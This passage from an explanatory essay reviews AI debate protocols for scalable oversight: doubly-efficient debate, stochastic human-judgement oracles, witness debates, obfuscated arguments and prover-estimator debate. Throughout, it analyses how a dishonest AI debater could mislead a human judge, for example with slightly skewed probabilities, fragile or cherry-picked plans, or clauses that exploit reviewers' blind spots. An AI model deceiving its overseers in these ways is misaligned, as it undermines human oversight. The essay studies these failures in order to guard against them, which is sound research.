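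This is the gate-checking game from the later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time*, with computation steps in place of gates and a human answer allowed in the disputed step. That paper also compares the gate-checking game with one that needs no written transcript, in which the debaters take turns choosing the next wire on a path from the circuit's output down to a single input. The judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit and one for the input. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bounds give 1,001 bits for this game and 23 for the written version. The written version requires Alice to write a million bits, most of which nobody will read, but they take up only about 130 kilobytes.

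The transcript also makes most of the rules about copies unnecessary. Alice finishes writing before Bob chooses a step, so she can't adapt her answer to his choice, and she has no other copies to coordinate with. The protocol uses only the part of the definition of cross-examination that lets the judge read a small part of the text. This seems to be an advantage over the exponential version, because missing equilibria aren't a concern.

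Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that any polynomial-time computation with access to human judgement can be checked with a constant number of human answers. They relate their protocols to process-based feedback, a training method in which people assess the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Debate would require less human work, since a person sees only the step that Bob picks.

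However, an honest Alice has to get every step right, including her predictions of what people would say. Suppose a review contains 10,000 questions of judgement and she predicts each answer correctly with probability 99.99%, independently of the others. She has a 37% chance of writing a transcript without a mistake. If she makes one, a strong enough Bob can point to it and win, even if correcting it would not change the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can simulate human judgement, and ask whether debaters with an approximately correct oracle could still win.

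### Earlier work on delegated computation

The term "doubly-efficient" comes from research on how a client with a small computer can pay someone to run a large computation and then check the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum with introducing doubly-efficient interactive proofs for this purpose. In these proofs, a single prover carries out a polynomial-time computation and convinces a verifier that the result is right, and the verifier spends much less time than the computation took.

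Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum later gave the best known result for computations with limited memory. Their verifier needs time proportional to S² times a power of log T, compared with S log T for the halving debate. The difference matters because, with T = 2²⁰, S² exceeds T once S passes 1,024 bits. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote, it was an open question whether a protocol with one prover could replace S² with S. The Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum protocol is also far more complicated than the debate, and it relies on the PCP theorem, so it doesn't work with a human oracle.

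Delegating computation to two provers also predates AI debate. *Refereed Learning* (2025), which lets two competing provers help a learner assess black-box models, traces this line of work back to 1988. *Competing Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* combines the single-prover method of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum with Feige and Kilian's competing provers, and its honest provers run in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. Bounded honest provers therefore existed before 2023, but this protocol inherits Feige and Kilian's algebra, so it doesn't work with a human oracle either.

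Canetti, Riva and Rothblum came closest to the halving debate. In their *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a weak client gives the same job to several servers and is certain to get the right answer if even one of them is honest. If two servers report different results, there must be a first step at which they agreed on the state before it and disagreed on the state after it. In one of their methods, a referee finds this step by binary search and executes it to learn which server got it wrong, or whether both did.

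During the search, the servers send short cryptographic commitments, which fix a state without revealing it, instead of their full states. Using commitments in a halving debate would also remove the factor S from most of the judge's work, but would give weaker protection. With the usual hash functions, a commitment is binding only because nobody has enough computing power to find two states with the same short code. A dishonest debater with unlimited computing power could find such a pair and switch between them, so such a protocol could not meet Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition.

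*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to neural network training. The referee first finds the training step at which two providers diverged, then the first operation in that step on which they disagree, such as a matrix multiplication. It carries out only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The providers split the disputed stretch into many parts at once instead of repeatedly halving it, because sending fewer than 100 short codes together is quicker than exchanging them over several rounds. With 20 saved checkpoints at each level, a provider repeats under 6% of the training to settle a dispute. With 100, it repeats under 1.1%, but the checkpoints then take up a few terabytes for a model with eight billion parameters.

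Arun and colleagues put the total overhead at less than a factor of ten, including a factor of at least two because more than one provider does the job. Cryptographic proofs of the same computations have an overhead of at least a factor of 10,000. Arun and colleagues suggest that the referee could be the client or, in decentralised training, a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain.

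Much of Arun and colleagues' work went into making honest providers get the same result. Computers round off decimal numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different graphics chips add numbers in different orders. Two honest providers could therefore get different results, and the referee would blame one of them. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes all hardware do the operations in the same order, which made running and training a model with a billion parameters about 60% slower on one common chip. Lawyers can also honestly disagree about clause 7, and no library can prevent that, so a debate about a contract needs rules that allow two honest people to give different answers to the same question.

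## When human judgement is random

In both deterministic protocols, a dispute over clause 7 ends when one human says whether the clause is ambiguous. Suppose 70% of lawyers would call it clear. An honest Alice writes "clear", Bob points to that step, and Alice loses whenever the judge happens to ask one of the other 30%. Bob can pick the most contested clause in every debate, so Alice can't protect herself by working carefully. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put noisy human judgement first among four challenges for the earlier theory of debate.

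Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace the deterministic oracle with a stochastic one. The new oracle assigns each question a probability of "yes" and draws every answer independently, so the same question can get different answers. They describe this as choosing a person at random and asking for that person's judgement. Developers already model people this way in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training language models on people's comparisons between two answers.

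The checklist M's verdict is now random as well. The correct answer is "yes" if M accepts with probability above 2/3, and "no" if it accepts with probability below 1/3. The protocol guarantees nothing about a draft that would pass half the time.

The stochastic oracle, like the deterministic one, is right by definition. A probability of 70% may mean that lawyers hold firm but conflicting views, or that every lawyer is unsure and might answer differently tomorrow. The oracle does not distinguish between the two cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that later work could separate inherent randomness from lack of knowledge, or use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

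### How small shifts add up

Nobody can measure a probability exactly, so a workable protocol has to allow a debater to say 70% when the true probability is 70.1%. But a computation of T steps can contain up to T judgements. If each probability is off by about 1/T, the combined errors can change the result by an amount that doesn't shrink as T grows.

Suppose a contract with 1,000 clauses is approved only if a reader calls every clause clear. If readers call each clause clear with probability 99.99%, the contract passes 90% of the time, but if the probability is 99.9%, it passes only 37% of the time. A few hundred answers about one clause would not be enough to reliably distinguish these two probabilities.

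Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how strongly the result may depend on the oracle. Let O be the true oracle and O′ any other, and let δ be the largest difference between them in the probability of "yes" on any single question. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x and every O′,

|P[M accepts x using O] − P[M accepts x using O′]| < K · δ.

In the contract example, δ is 0.0009 and the result changes by 0.54, so K is at least about 600. K grows in proportion to the number of clauses, which is close to the worst case. Any machine that runs for T steps has a K of order T or less, because T answers that each change with probability δ can change the result with probability at most Tδ.

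A majority vote with a clear margin is much more robust. Suppose the instructions approve a draft if most of T answers are favourable, and each answer is favourable with probability 60%. If all these probabilities shift by the same amount, and by less than ten percentage points, the majority stays in place and the probability of approval changes by at most five times the shift. A larger shift may reverse the decision, but no probability can change by more than 1, which is at most ten times the shift. So K = 10 is enough for any number of answers. In general, K is at most 1 divided by the margin over 50%. When the answers are almost evenly split, K grows roughly like √T.

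Brown-Cohen and colleagues justify the condition by arguing that a result which fails it is hardly worth computing. They compare two statistics from a survey: the share of people who answered "yes" and whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Suppose each of 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The expected share moves by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but the odd-or-even result is correct only 57% of the time.

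This argument is convincing for odd and even numbers but less so for contracts. Whether a document is free of ambiguous clauses is a meaningful question, and the paper's motivating example is a contract that a single misplaced character can ruin. Instructions that apply this standard literally have a K of order T.

Sometimes the instructions can be changed to lower K. If at least 90% of readers would call each of the 1,000 clauses clear, M can query 101 readers about each clause and use the majority answer. Small shifts in the probabilities then have almost no effect on the majority answer for any clause, so K = 5 is enough. The debaters must simulate 101,000 judgements instead of 1,000, while the judge still checks only one. This doesn't help with a clause on which readers are evenly divided.

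### The rules

Alice claims that M accepts the input with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this. All parties know K, which sets the precision of the debate through the number d = ⌈150K⌉, meaning 150K rounded up. The debaters then build a transcript of M together, one bit per round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prescribe the following steps for round t:

1. Alice states a probability p̂ that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
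2. Each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. Both numbers should be uniformly random.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole part, which gives their sum modulo 1.
4. Alice writes a 1 if the result is at most p̂, and a 0 otherwise.
5. Bob may abort the debate. He should do so if Alice has broken the rules, for instance by stating a wrong probability.

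If Bob never aborts, the judge consults no one and accepts if the last bit is 1. If Bob aborts in round t, the judge ignores the rest of the computation and tests only the probability p̂ that Alice stated in that round. If that round's bit is a human answer, the judge puts the question to r = 192d² ln 100 randomly drawn people. Alice loses if the share of "yes" answers differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise.

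Most steps of a computation involve no human judgement. When M adds one to a counter, the next bit follows from the earlier ones, so the correct p̂ is 0 or 1. The judge can check such a step by carrying it out.

Suppose clause 7 is the next item on the checklist, and Alice says that a reader would call it ambiguous with probability 0.3. The copies supply 0.62 and 0.90, which add up to 1.52. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.52, which is more than 0.3, so Alice records that the reader found the clause clear. The debate continues as if a real reader had given that answer. Bob can object only that 0.3 is the wrong probability, not that most lawyers would have answered differently.

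Alice no longer has to predict every answer correctly. She can still win if all her probabilities are slightly wrong, but for K = 1 the judge's tolerance is only 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points.

### Why neither debater can bias the draw

The draw is fair as long as one debater's number is uniformly random and the other debater has to choose without seeing it. If the numbers are treated as turns of a clock hand, the honest debater's number moves the hand to a random position and the other number moves it on by some amount. The hand is still equally likely to point anywhere, whatever that amount is, so the next bit is 1 with probability exactly p̂.

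The copies can't communicate, which is essential because it stops either from adapting its number to the other's. If Bob knew that the honest number was 0.62, he could answer 0.50, bringing the result to 0.12 and forcing a 1, or answer 0.90 and force a 0. The honest side also needs a real source of randomness, which a developer could supply from outside the model.

Bob can still interfere in one way, because he sees the new bit before he decides whether to abort. A dishonest Bob can let favourable draws stand and abort as soon as one goes against him. But if Alice's probability is accurate, the judge will confirm it with probability above 98%, and she wins. Aborting therefore helps Bob only if Alice's chance of winning is already higher than that, and it can never push her chance below 98%.

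### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 6.2 covers any set of yes-or-no questions that a K-Lipschitz machine can decide in T steps. Completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5, so the honest debater wins with probability at least 60% on either side, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates raises this probability to at least 99%. The honest debaters run in O(K²T log T) time. The judge makes O(K²) queries of length l and runs in O(K² + l log T) time.

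The proof compares a debate that Bob never aborts with an ordinary run of M. Each bit in the debate comes from a fair draw with the probability Alice stated, so the transcript looks like a run of M whose oracle answers "yes" with those probabilities instead of the true ones. If every stated probability is within 1/d of the true one, the Lipschitz condition limits the change in the result to K/d, which is at most 1/150.

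Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and Alice is honest. She simulates each judgement 192d² ln(100T) times and states the share of "yes" answers. Each estimate is within 1/(8d) of the true value except with probability 1/(50T), so the chance of a bad estimate anywhere in the T rounds is at most 1/50. With the altered oracle, M still accepts with probability at least 2/3 − 1/150 = 0.66. Multiplying this by 49/50 for Alice's possible bad estimates and by 49/50 again for the judge's possible sampling error after an abort gives about 0.634, which is above 3/5.

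Now suppose the correct answer is "no" and Bob is honest. He makes his own estimate in each round and aborts if Alice's figure differs from it by 1/(2d) or more. His threshold is twice the judge's, so when he aborts, the judge will very probably agree with him. If Alice states a probability that is wrong by more than 3/(4d), Bob almost certainly aborts and she wins with probability below 1/25. If she stays closer to the truth in every round, the transcript looks like a run of M with an oracle within 1/d of the true one, which raises her chance of winning from 1/3 by at most 1/150. Adding 1/25 and 1/50 for sampling errors gives an upper bound of exactly 2/5 on her chance of winning.

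However, the printed proof tacitly assumes that M never puts the same question to people twice. Suppose the instructions are to ask people one question two million times, and accept if the first million answers contain at least 707 more "yes" answers than the second million. If people are evenly divided on the question, this happens about 16% of the time, so the correct verdict is to reject. Any other fixed probability of "yes" makes such a lead rarer, and the instructions satisfy the Lipschitz condition with K = 1. But a dishonest Alice can state the probability of "yes" as 50.1% in the first million rounds and 49.9% in the second. Both figures are within the judge's tolerance, so Bob gains nothing by aborting. The first million answers then contain 2,000 more "yes" answers than the second million on average, and the judge accepts about 97% of the time.

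The mistake is that the altered oracle has a single probability for each question, while Alice can state a different one each time the question comes up. The theorem still holds if the position in the transcript counts as part of the question, because the Lipschitz condition must then hold even when the two halves shift in opposite directions. K is then of order √T for these instructions, so the theorem gives no saving for them. Majority votes keep their small K, because the best Alice can do there is push every answer the same way.

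### The machine-checked version

Irving and his co-authors also wrote the theorem and its proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They did it mainly to learn the language. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper a baby step, but said that follow-up results could now use the basic definitions. Those results might involve several oracles, for example one for human judgement and another for rules of thumb that only the machines have.

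The code closely follows the rules above, with two changes. The random draw comes from outside the debate instead of from the debaters' copies, and Bob decides whether to accept Alice's probability before the draw, so his decision can't depend on the bit. In every round, the code also gives Alice, Bob and the judge the whole list of earlier bits. That list grows each round, so no question is repeated, which appears to close the gap in the printed proof.

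*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes a computer-checked proof that the honest side wins with the stated probabilities. The code also counts each player's oracle queries, but not memory or other running time. Its Lipschitz condition is slightly weaker than the paper's, because it has to hold only for the input under debate and not for every possible input. This makes the theorem slightly stronger, since it also covers instructions that are robust for the contract under debate but fragile for others.

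A proof in Lean rules out errors in the derivation, but it can't show that people answer independently or that a language model can accurately state the probabilities of their answers.

### How large the constant is

For fixed K, the judge makes O(1) queries, a number that doesn't depend on T but can still be large. With K = 1, d is 150, and one abort requires 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 19.9 million, answers to the same question. With K = 10, as for the 60% majority, it requires about two billion.

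Some growth with K is expected, because the judge has to measure each probability more precisely when a result is very sensitive to the oracle. Halving a poll's margin of error takes four times as many respondents. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of about three percentage points, while the judge here works with a tolerance of 0.17 points or less.

The factor of 20 million comes from a proof that nobody tried to optimise, and two easy changes reduce it a great deal. The first is to use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error that is stronger than the one in the printed proof and needs only a sixth as many samples. The second is to let the altered oracle change the result by 1/20 instead of 1/150, which makes d equal to 20K. Completeness then falls to 0.59 and soundness rises to 0.44, which still leaves the honest side ahead. With both changes, the judge needs about 59,000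 answers when K = 1. The Lean version has its own constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to "trust the formalized constants".

The judge could instead run M directly, without the debaters, using at most T queries. The debate saves human labour only if K² times the constant is below T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the savings non-trivial when K = o(√T), meaning that K grows more slowly than √T. With the printed constant and K = 1, the debate would be guaranteed to save human judgements only if the computation contained more than 20 million of them. Even a threshold of 59,000 would exclude almost every contract.

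In practice, fewer answers would often be enough. If Alice says 75% and the truth is 50%, a hundred people's answers are enough to show that she is wrong, and a judge could stop asking as soon as the result was clear. The full sample is necessary only when her figure is close to the edge of the tolerance. A debate that Bob doesn't abort needs no human answers.

The honest debaters need more computation. For K = 1 and T = 1,000, the prescribed strategy simulates each human answer about 50 million times to estimate its probability. The number of simulations is polynomial, as the theorem requires, but a language model would more plausibly state a probability directly. The theorem applies to such a model only if its probabilities are accurate enough, which in this case means within about a twelfth of a percentage point.

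The judge doesn't need a debate to decide a simple majority vote. If 60% of all answers would be favourable, asking people 55 randomly chosen questions gives the right verdict more than 90% of the time. A debate is more useful when each answer determines the next question, because the judge then can't pick questions at random from a list.

### One objection in a meta-analysis

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan for a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. The plan is to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. The researcher would then pool the results with a statistical model that allows the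 effect to differ between studies, and look for why it differs.

This plan is the machine M. The statistics are ordinary computation, but judging whether a study has a clear flaw requires a query to the oracle. Alice carries out the plan and lists everything needed to check her work, such as the passages that led her to include or exclude each study.

Suppose Alice excludes a study after stating that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. Bob thinks this probability is wrong and aborts. The judge sends human raters this one question, along with the relevant text. They don't have to read the other studies or check the statistics. If the share of raters who see a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins the whole debate. Otherwise, Bob wins.

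"Close enough" depends on K, which is small if the conclusion about caffeine would still hold after small changes in how people judge the studies. Even for K = 1, if Alice says that 75% of raters would see a flaw, the printed protocol requires the actual share to be between 74.8% and 75.2%. If 95% see one, Alice loses, even though nearly everyone agrees that the study should be excluded. She loses because her probability is wrong. By her figure, the study would stay in the analysis 25% of the time, but people would keep it only 5% of the time.

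## Proposed solutions and the fully written argument

In the caffeine example, the researcher writes the plan and the AI only carries it out. Often people will want the AI to write the plan too, and to explain why it is a good one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such problems arguably the most important for scalable oversight, and extend their protocols to cover them.

### Debate with a witness

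A witness, written w, is the solution Alice proposes together with her argument for it. The machine M now contains instructions for checking a solution rather than finding one. It receives the question x and the witness w, can query the oracle O, and must finish in polynomial time.

A set of yes-or-no questions belongs to NP^O if the answer to x is "yes" exactly when M accepts some witness of polynomial length. MA^O is defined similarly, but M can use randomness. If the answer is "yes", M accepts some witness with probability above 2/3. If the answer is "no", M accepts each witness with probability below 1/3.

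Suppose the researcher just asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and tells the AI to write a plan, justify each step and then carry it out. The plan and its justification are the witness. M checks that every step of the plan is clearly correct, given its justification, and then executes the plan. Both tasks require many human judgements.

Alice begins the debate by stating w. The debaters then take x and w together as the input and use the written-transcript protocol if human judgement is deterministic, or the protocol with stated probabilities if it is random.

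The proofs take a few lines. If a valid witness exists, an honest Alice states it and wins for the same reasons as before. If none exists, M rejects whatever she submits, so she is defending a false claim about a fixed computation and Bob can refute it. Bob only has to check the witness she submits, out of about 10³⁰¹ possible witnesses of 1,000 bits.

Theorem 7.1 covers NP^O. The honest side always wins, and the judge needs the same resources as in the written-transcript protocol. The theorem states that the honest debaters run in O(T) time, but its proof relies on the written-transcript protocol, in which they need O(T log T). The summary table in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conference version also gives O(T log T).

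Theorem 7.2 covers MA^O when M is K-Lipschitz. Its bounds are the same as those of the earlier protocol for random judgement, including the honest side's 60% chance of winning.

The two theorems do not go beyond MA, the limit that Barnes and Christiano had found for polynomial-time debaters, but they make the amount of human work needed to check a solution independent of T.

### Finding the solution is Alice's problem

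Both theorems contain the words "given a witness w", so the polynomial bound on an honest Alice's running time excludes the time she spends finding w. For example, a factor of RSA-2048 is a witness that the number is composite. The judge can check it with one division, and Alice counts as efficient under the theorems even though nobody knows how to find the factor in a reasonable time.

An honest model could still need to search through all possible solutions before the debate starts. This weakens one of the advantages Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim, that limiting the honest debater's computation rules out protocols in which an honest model could win only by such a search. The claim does hold for the debate itself.

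The theorems are about supervision, so this is not a flaw in the proofs. Training by other means may make a model good at finding solutions, and debate then has to reward the correct ones. In their slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate the work with the idea that verifying a solution is easier than finding one.

The judge therefore learns less from a verdict against Alice than from a verdict for her. If she submits a poor plan, she loses, even if a good plan exists that she failed to find. Establishing that the answer is "no" requires a checkable argument for "no". In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider only problems where the correct answer has such an argument, whether that answer is "yes" or "no".

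### Alice chooses what people check

A proposed solution can be harder to supervise than a fixed task. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this with an example from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's biography of the New York official Robert Moses. Moses, who held no elected office, drafted state laws with a few key phrases that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who sponsored and passed the laws didn't notice. The post proposes involving an equally competent "anti-Robert Moses" in the drafting.

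In a debate with a witness, the witness w would be the draft law and an explanation of each clause. Bob would point to the phrase that grants the power, and a human would judge only that phrase. But soundness requires M to reject every bad draft, including one that Alice has designed to exploit people's blind spots. If readers would reliably approve the phrase even after Bob pointed to it, M accepts the draft, which is then a valid solution under the theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle is wrong about some questions, either a limited set chosen in the worst possible way or a random selection.

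Alice can also choose a plan that is too fragile. Suppose the protocol uses K = 1, and her plan answers "yes" only if 1,000 human judgements all come out favourable. Each is favourable with probability 99.85%, so the true chance of a "yes" is 22%. If she states every probability as 100%, each error is 0.15 percentage points, within the judge's tolerance of about 0.17, so she wins almost every time. Theorem 7.2 excludes this case by assuming that M is K-Lipschitz for every witness Alice could submit. In practice, M would need instructions to reject fragile plans before carrying them out.

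A third difficulty is that a "yes" may show only that some acceptable plan gives that answer. Suppose there are twenty defensible ways to pool the caffeine studies, and three of them find an improvement. Alice can submit one of the three, and every step will pass, but the judge won't have learned that caffeine improves learning. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* mentions a familiar form of this problem, in which a research agent calculates hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then chooses the most surprising one to analyse. M prevents this only if its standard for a plan is strict enough that no two acceptable plans can give opposite answers.

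### Every objection answered in advance

The main restriction on these protocols is that they require a complete written argument of polynomial length. Alice must be able to write all of it, and a patient human must be able to check each step.

This requirement keeps out obfuscated arguments. In the factoring example, Alice could claim that a range of numbers contained no factor without having examined it, and Bob had to find the factor himself. Here she can't leave a range unexamined. If she writes "there is no factor between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰¹", M then checks whether that step is clearly correct as it stands, and a person would say it isn't. Bob can object to the missing support without knowing whether the range contains a factor.

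He can also go through every step, predicting what a human would say about each, so he will come across any false claim.

In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an AI coder that submits a large change to a codebase and an AI reviewer that checks it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function on that input, and the reviewer disputes one step, a library call. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. A human can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

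In doubly-efficient debate, the coder must document how and why every piece of the code works before anyone objects, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. That documentation must include the library version and the equivalent fact for every other call.

Suppose the change involves 50 functions, the case for each function rests on 20 facts, and each of those rests on 20 more. The full documentation contains 20,000 facts at the lowest level. If the reviewer could choose one function and then one fact about it, the coder would have to state only 50 + 20 + 20 = 90 things. Each further level multiplies the full documentation by 20 but adds only 20 things for the coder to state.

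Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice. It may be small for a contract review, because the checklist is already a complete argument and a model can write thousands of lines with little compute. The sacrifice matters much more for large software projects, where people rarely write such documentation even for their own code.

### Arguments that are too long to write

The protocols work well for the contract checklist and the caffeine plan. In both cases, a model can write a complete argument, and a human could check all of it given enough time.

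The protocols don't cover problems that an AI can solve without being able to write such an argument. For example, a model may have learned a reliable shortcut from its training data. If asked to justify an answer, it could honestly reply that it had seen many similar cases, but a human can't check this without going through the cases. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a justification about as long as the model's entire training dataset. Using the shortcut might take a tiny fraction of the time needed to write that justification, so a protocol that makes Alice write it out is useless in practice.

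Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow that a powerful AI could perform polynomial-time computations that have no human-checkable transcript of polynomial length. The later post gives a reason to doubt this, based on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary computer can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, so a human-checkable version of the AI's reasoning should be only polynomially longer, though that can still be far too long in practice.

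The argument from simulation seems weaker than it looks. A person could check every multiplication in a complete transcript of a neural network's computation and confirm that the output is "yes", but this wouldn't give anyone a reason to think that "yes" is correct.

The protocols also don't cover problems whose only known arguments are exponentially long. To prove that White can force a win in a long game of Go, Alice might have to write down a reply to every sequence of moves Black could make. Doubly-efficient debate gives no useful guarantee here because T is exponential, so only the 2018 protocol, with its unbounded debaters, covers such games.

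### Supervising the steps

Requiring a full argument makes debate similar to process-based feedback. If trainers reward only outcomes, they may reward a plan that reaches the right answer by accident or one whose harm appears later. Trainers who judge the steps can reject such a plan before anyone acts on it.

The theorems apply to the argument Alice writes, not to how she found her solution. She may find a plan by intuition and work out the justification afterwards, and she still wins if the justification is honest. So the method can supervise written reasoning, but it gives no access to the model's internal reasoning, which may differ.

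Mathematics suits this approach because a proof is supposed to be a complete written argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* cites Shao and colleagues (2025) on large-scale training for mathematical reasoning, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. This setup resembles debate, but the work doesn't show that the theorems' guarantees hold for the trained models.

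### A possible middle ground

Brown-Cohen and colleagues end their paper by asking whether there is an intermediate model. In such a model, the honest debater would always have an efficient strategy, as in their protocols, but the debate would not require a human-checkable transcript of polynomial length.

Expanding only the step Bob disputes greatly shortens what Alice has to write, but it allows obfuscation again. Alice first writes a short argument in steps that only an AI can judge, then expands the disputed one. If each of a million steps expands into another million, she writes two million steps instead of a trillion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that even with this single level of expansion, Alice can fill the short argument with questions that neither debater can answer, so Bob doesn't know which step to expand.

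The post explores a way for Bob to expose such bluffing. In the factoring example, he could multiply two large primes of his choosing and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain range contains a factor of the product. If she confidently says no, as she did in the debate, he produces the factor. He has planted a solution, which the post calls a trapdoor, in a problem that is otherwise too hard for both of them.

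For this to work in general, Bob must be able to create such problems, and Alice must be unable to tell them from those in real debates. The post gives a counterexample based on cryptographic hash functions, for which nobody can feasibly work backwards from an output to an input. If the puzzle is to find an input that gives a prescribed output, Bob can't plant a solution without first solving the puzzle himself. He can plant one only if he may choose the output, by picking any input and using its hash as the target.

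One reader asked why Alice couldn't just tell Bob that she didn't know. The respondent conceded that saying so would count against her only if Bob's problem was known to be about as hard as the original, and that nobody had found a useful way to formalise this. The respondent added that a different protocol with better properties was coming. This was presumably prover-estimator debate, in which Bob can express doubt as a probability without having to find the flaw.

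## Debate in which one side gives probabilities

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but possibly neither the programmer nor the reviewer knows where they are. Under the earlier recursive rules, the reviewer has to pick a faulty part, so he will probably lose. In prover-estimator debate, he instead gives the probability that each part is correct, and the programmer has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong.

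Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released the protocol in June 2025. A corrected version from July 2026 has a new definition of stability and different numbers in both main theorems.

### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a depth d and a rule for computing a claim's answer from the answers to its q sub-claims. They also agree on a number ρ ≥ 1 that limits how much small errors in the sub-claims may affect the conclusion. The reward ratio is r = 1/ρ.

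Alice answers the question with yes or no, and Bob states the probability p that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw turns p into a yes or a no. If the draw agrees with Alice's answer, she receives r^(d+1). The debate then goes through rounds numbered from k = d down to k = 1, each with the same steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability p for the current claim is too low (a = 1), too high (a = −1) or about right (a = 0).
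2. Alice splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how the answer to one depends on the answers to others.
4. A trusted random draw gives every sub-claim a yes or no according to Bob's probabilities. The agreed rule turns these answers into a result m for the current claim, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
5. Alice receives rᵏ · a · (m − p), and Bob receives the same amount with the opposite sign.
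6. Alice picks one sub-claim, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new p.

After d splits, the remaining question is one a human can answer directly. A fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the piece of the argument the question refers to, so Alice can't tailor the evidence to the dispute. Alice again says whether Bob's p is too low or too high. She then receives a · (m − p), with the human's answer in place of m.

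The rewards before the last round depend on whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Suppose he says a code change has a 60% chance of working, then gives probabilities for the sub-claims that together imply 97%. If Alice said that 60% was too low, she earns 0.37 · rᵏ on average in that round. She earns nothing for an inconsistency unless she predicts its direction.

Completeness and soundness are now defined by Alice's average payoff, because nobody declares a winner. Completeness requires that an honest Alice can secure a certain positive amount, and soundness requires that an Alice who always lies gets close to zero.

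### What an honest Alice needs

An honest Alice needs a single strategy that correctly answers the original question and every sub-claim the decomposition produces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition provable if such a strategy is available to her, and they allow it to fail on a small fraction γ of the questions.

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving explained why the theory needs this condition. One could use algebra over finite fields to rewrite a problem so that very many pieces of evidence bear on each claim. The argument would then be very robust in theory, but Alice might be unable to evaluate the evidence.

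The argument also has to be stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold however the errors are correlated.

Suppose Alice supports her code change with three sets of tests, and everyone agrees that the change works if at least two of the sets are sound. All three are sound, but Bob gives each a 10% chance of being unsound. He can concentrate his doubt on pairs by giving each of the three possible pairs a 5% chance of being the two unsound sets. Each set belongs to two pairs, so it has a 10% chance of being unsound, while the conclusion has a 15% chance of failing. No other arrangement gives the conclusion a higher chance of failing, so ρ = 1.5. If the conclusion needed all three sets, Bob could arrange his doubt so that no two sets are ever unsound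 together. His 10% doubt about each set would then become 30% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ = 3.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the condition to a routine check in meta-analysis, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see whether the overall result changes. They also show that ρ-stability is the same as a bound on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from query complexity theory.

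Stability explains why the rewards grow towards the end. In the code change example, with ρ = 1.5 and two levels of splitting, the rewards are worth up to 0.30 at the start, 0.44 and 0.67 in the two rounds of splitting, and 1 in the last round. If Bob truthfully says that the change works with probability 100%, Alice receives 0.30 at the start and nothing afterwards.

Suppose Bob lies and says 60%. Alice's opening reward falls to 0.18 on average. To make his later numbers fit the 60%, Bob must doubt at least one set of tests by 40%/1.5, or 27%. Alice picks that set and splits it into three parts in the same way, and Bob must doubt at least one part by 18%. A human then confirms that this part is sound. Since Alice said that Bob's probability was too low, she receives another 0.18, which brings her total to 0.36 and leaves Bob worse off than if he had told the truth.

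At each split, Bob's error can shrink by a factor of 1.5, and the reward for exposing it grows by the same factor. If every round were worth one point, he could take 0.40 points from Alice at the start and lose only 0.18 at the end. If he switched to truthful probabilities halfway, they would not fit his earlier number, and he would lose points for the mismatch in that round.

The general proof adds up the same amounts. If Bob's opening probability is wrong by e, Alice's total is at least r^(d+1) + (r^d − r^(d+1)) · e. This is smallest when e is zero, so she can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, however much computing power he has, which is the completeness half of Theorem 6.1. If the decomposition is provable on all but a fraction γ of the questions and stable on all but a fraction γ, the bound holds for at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them.

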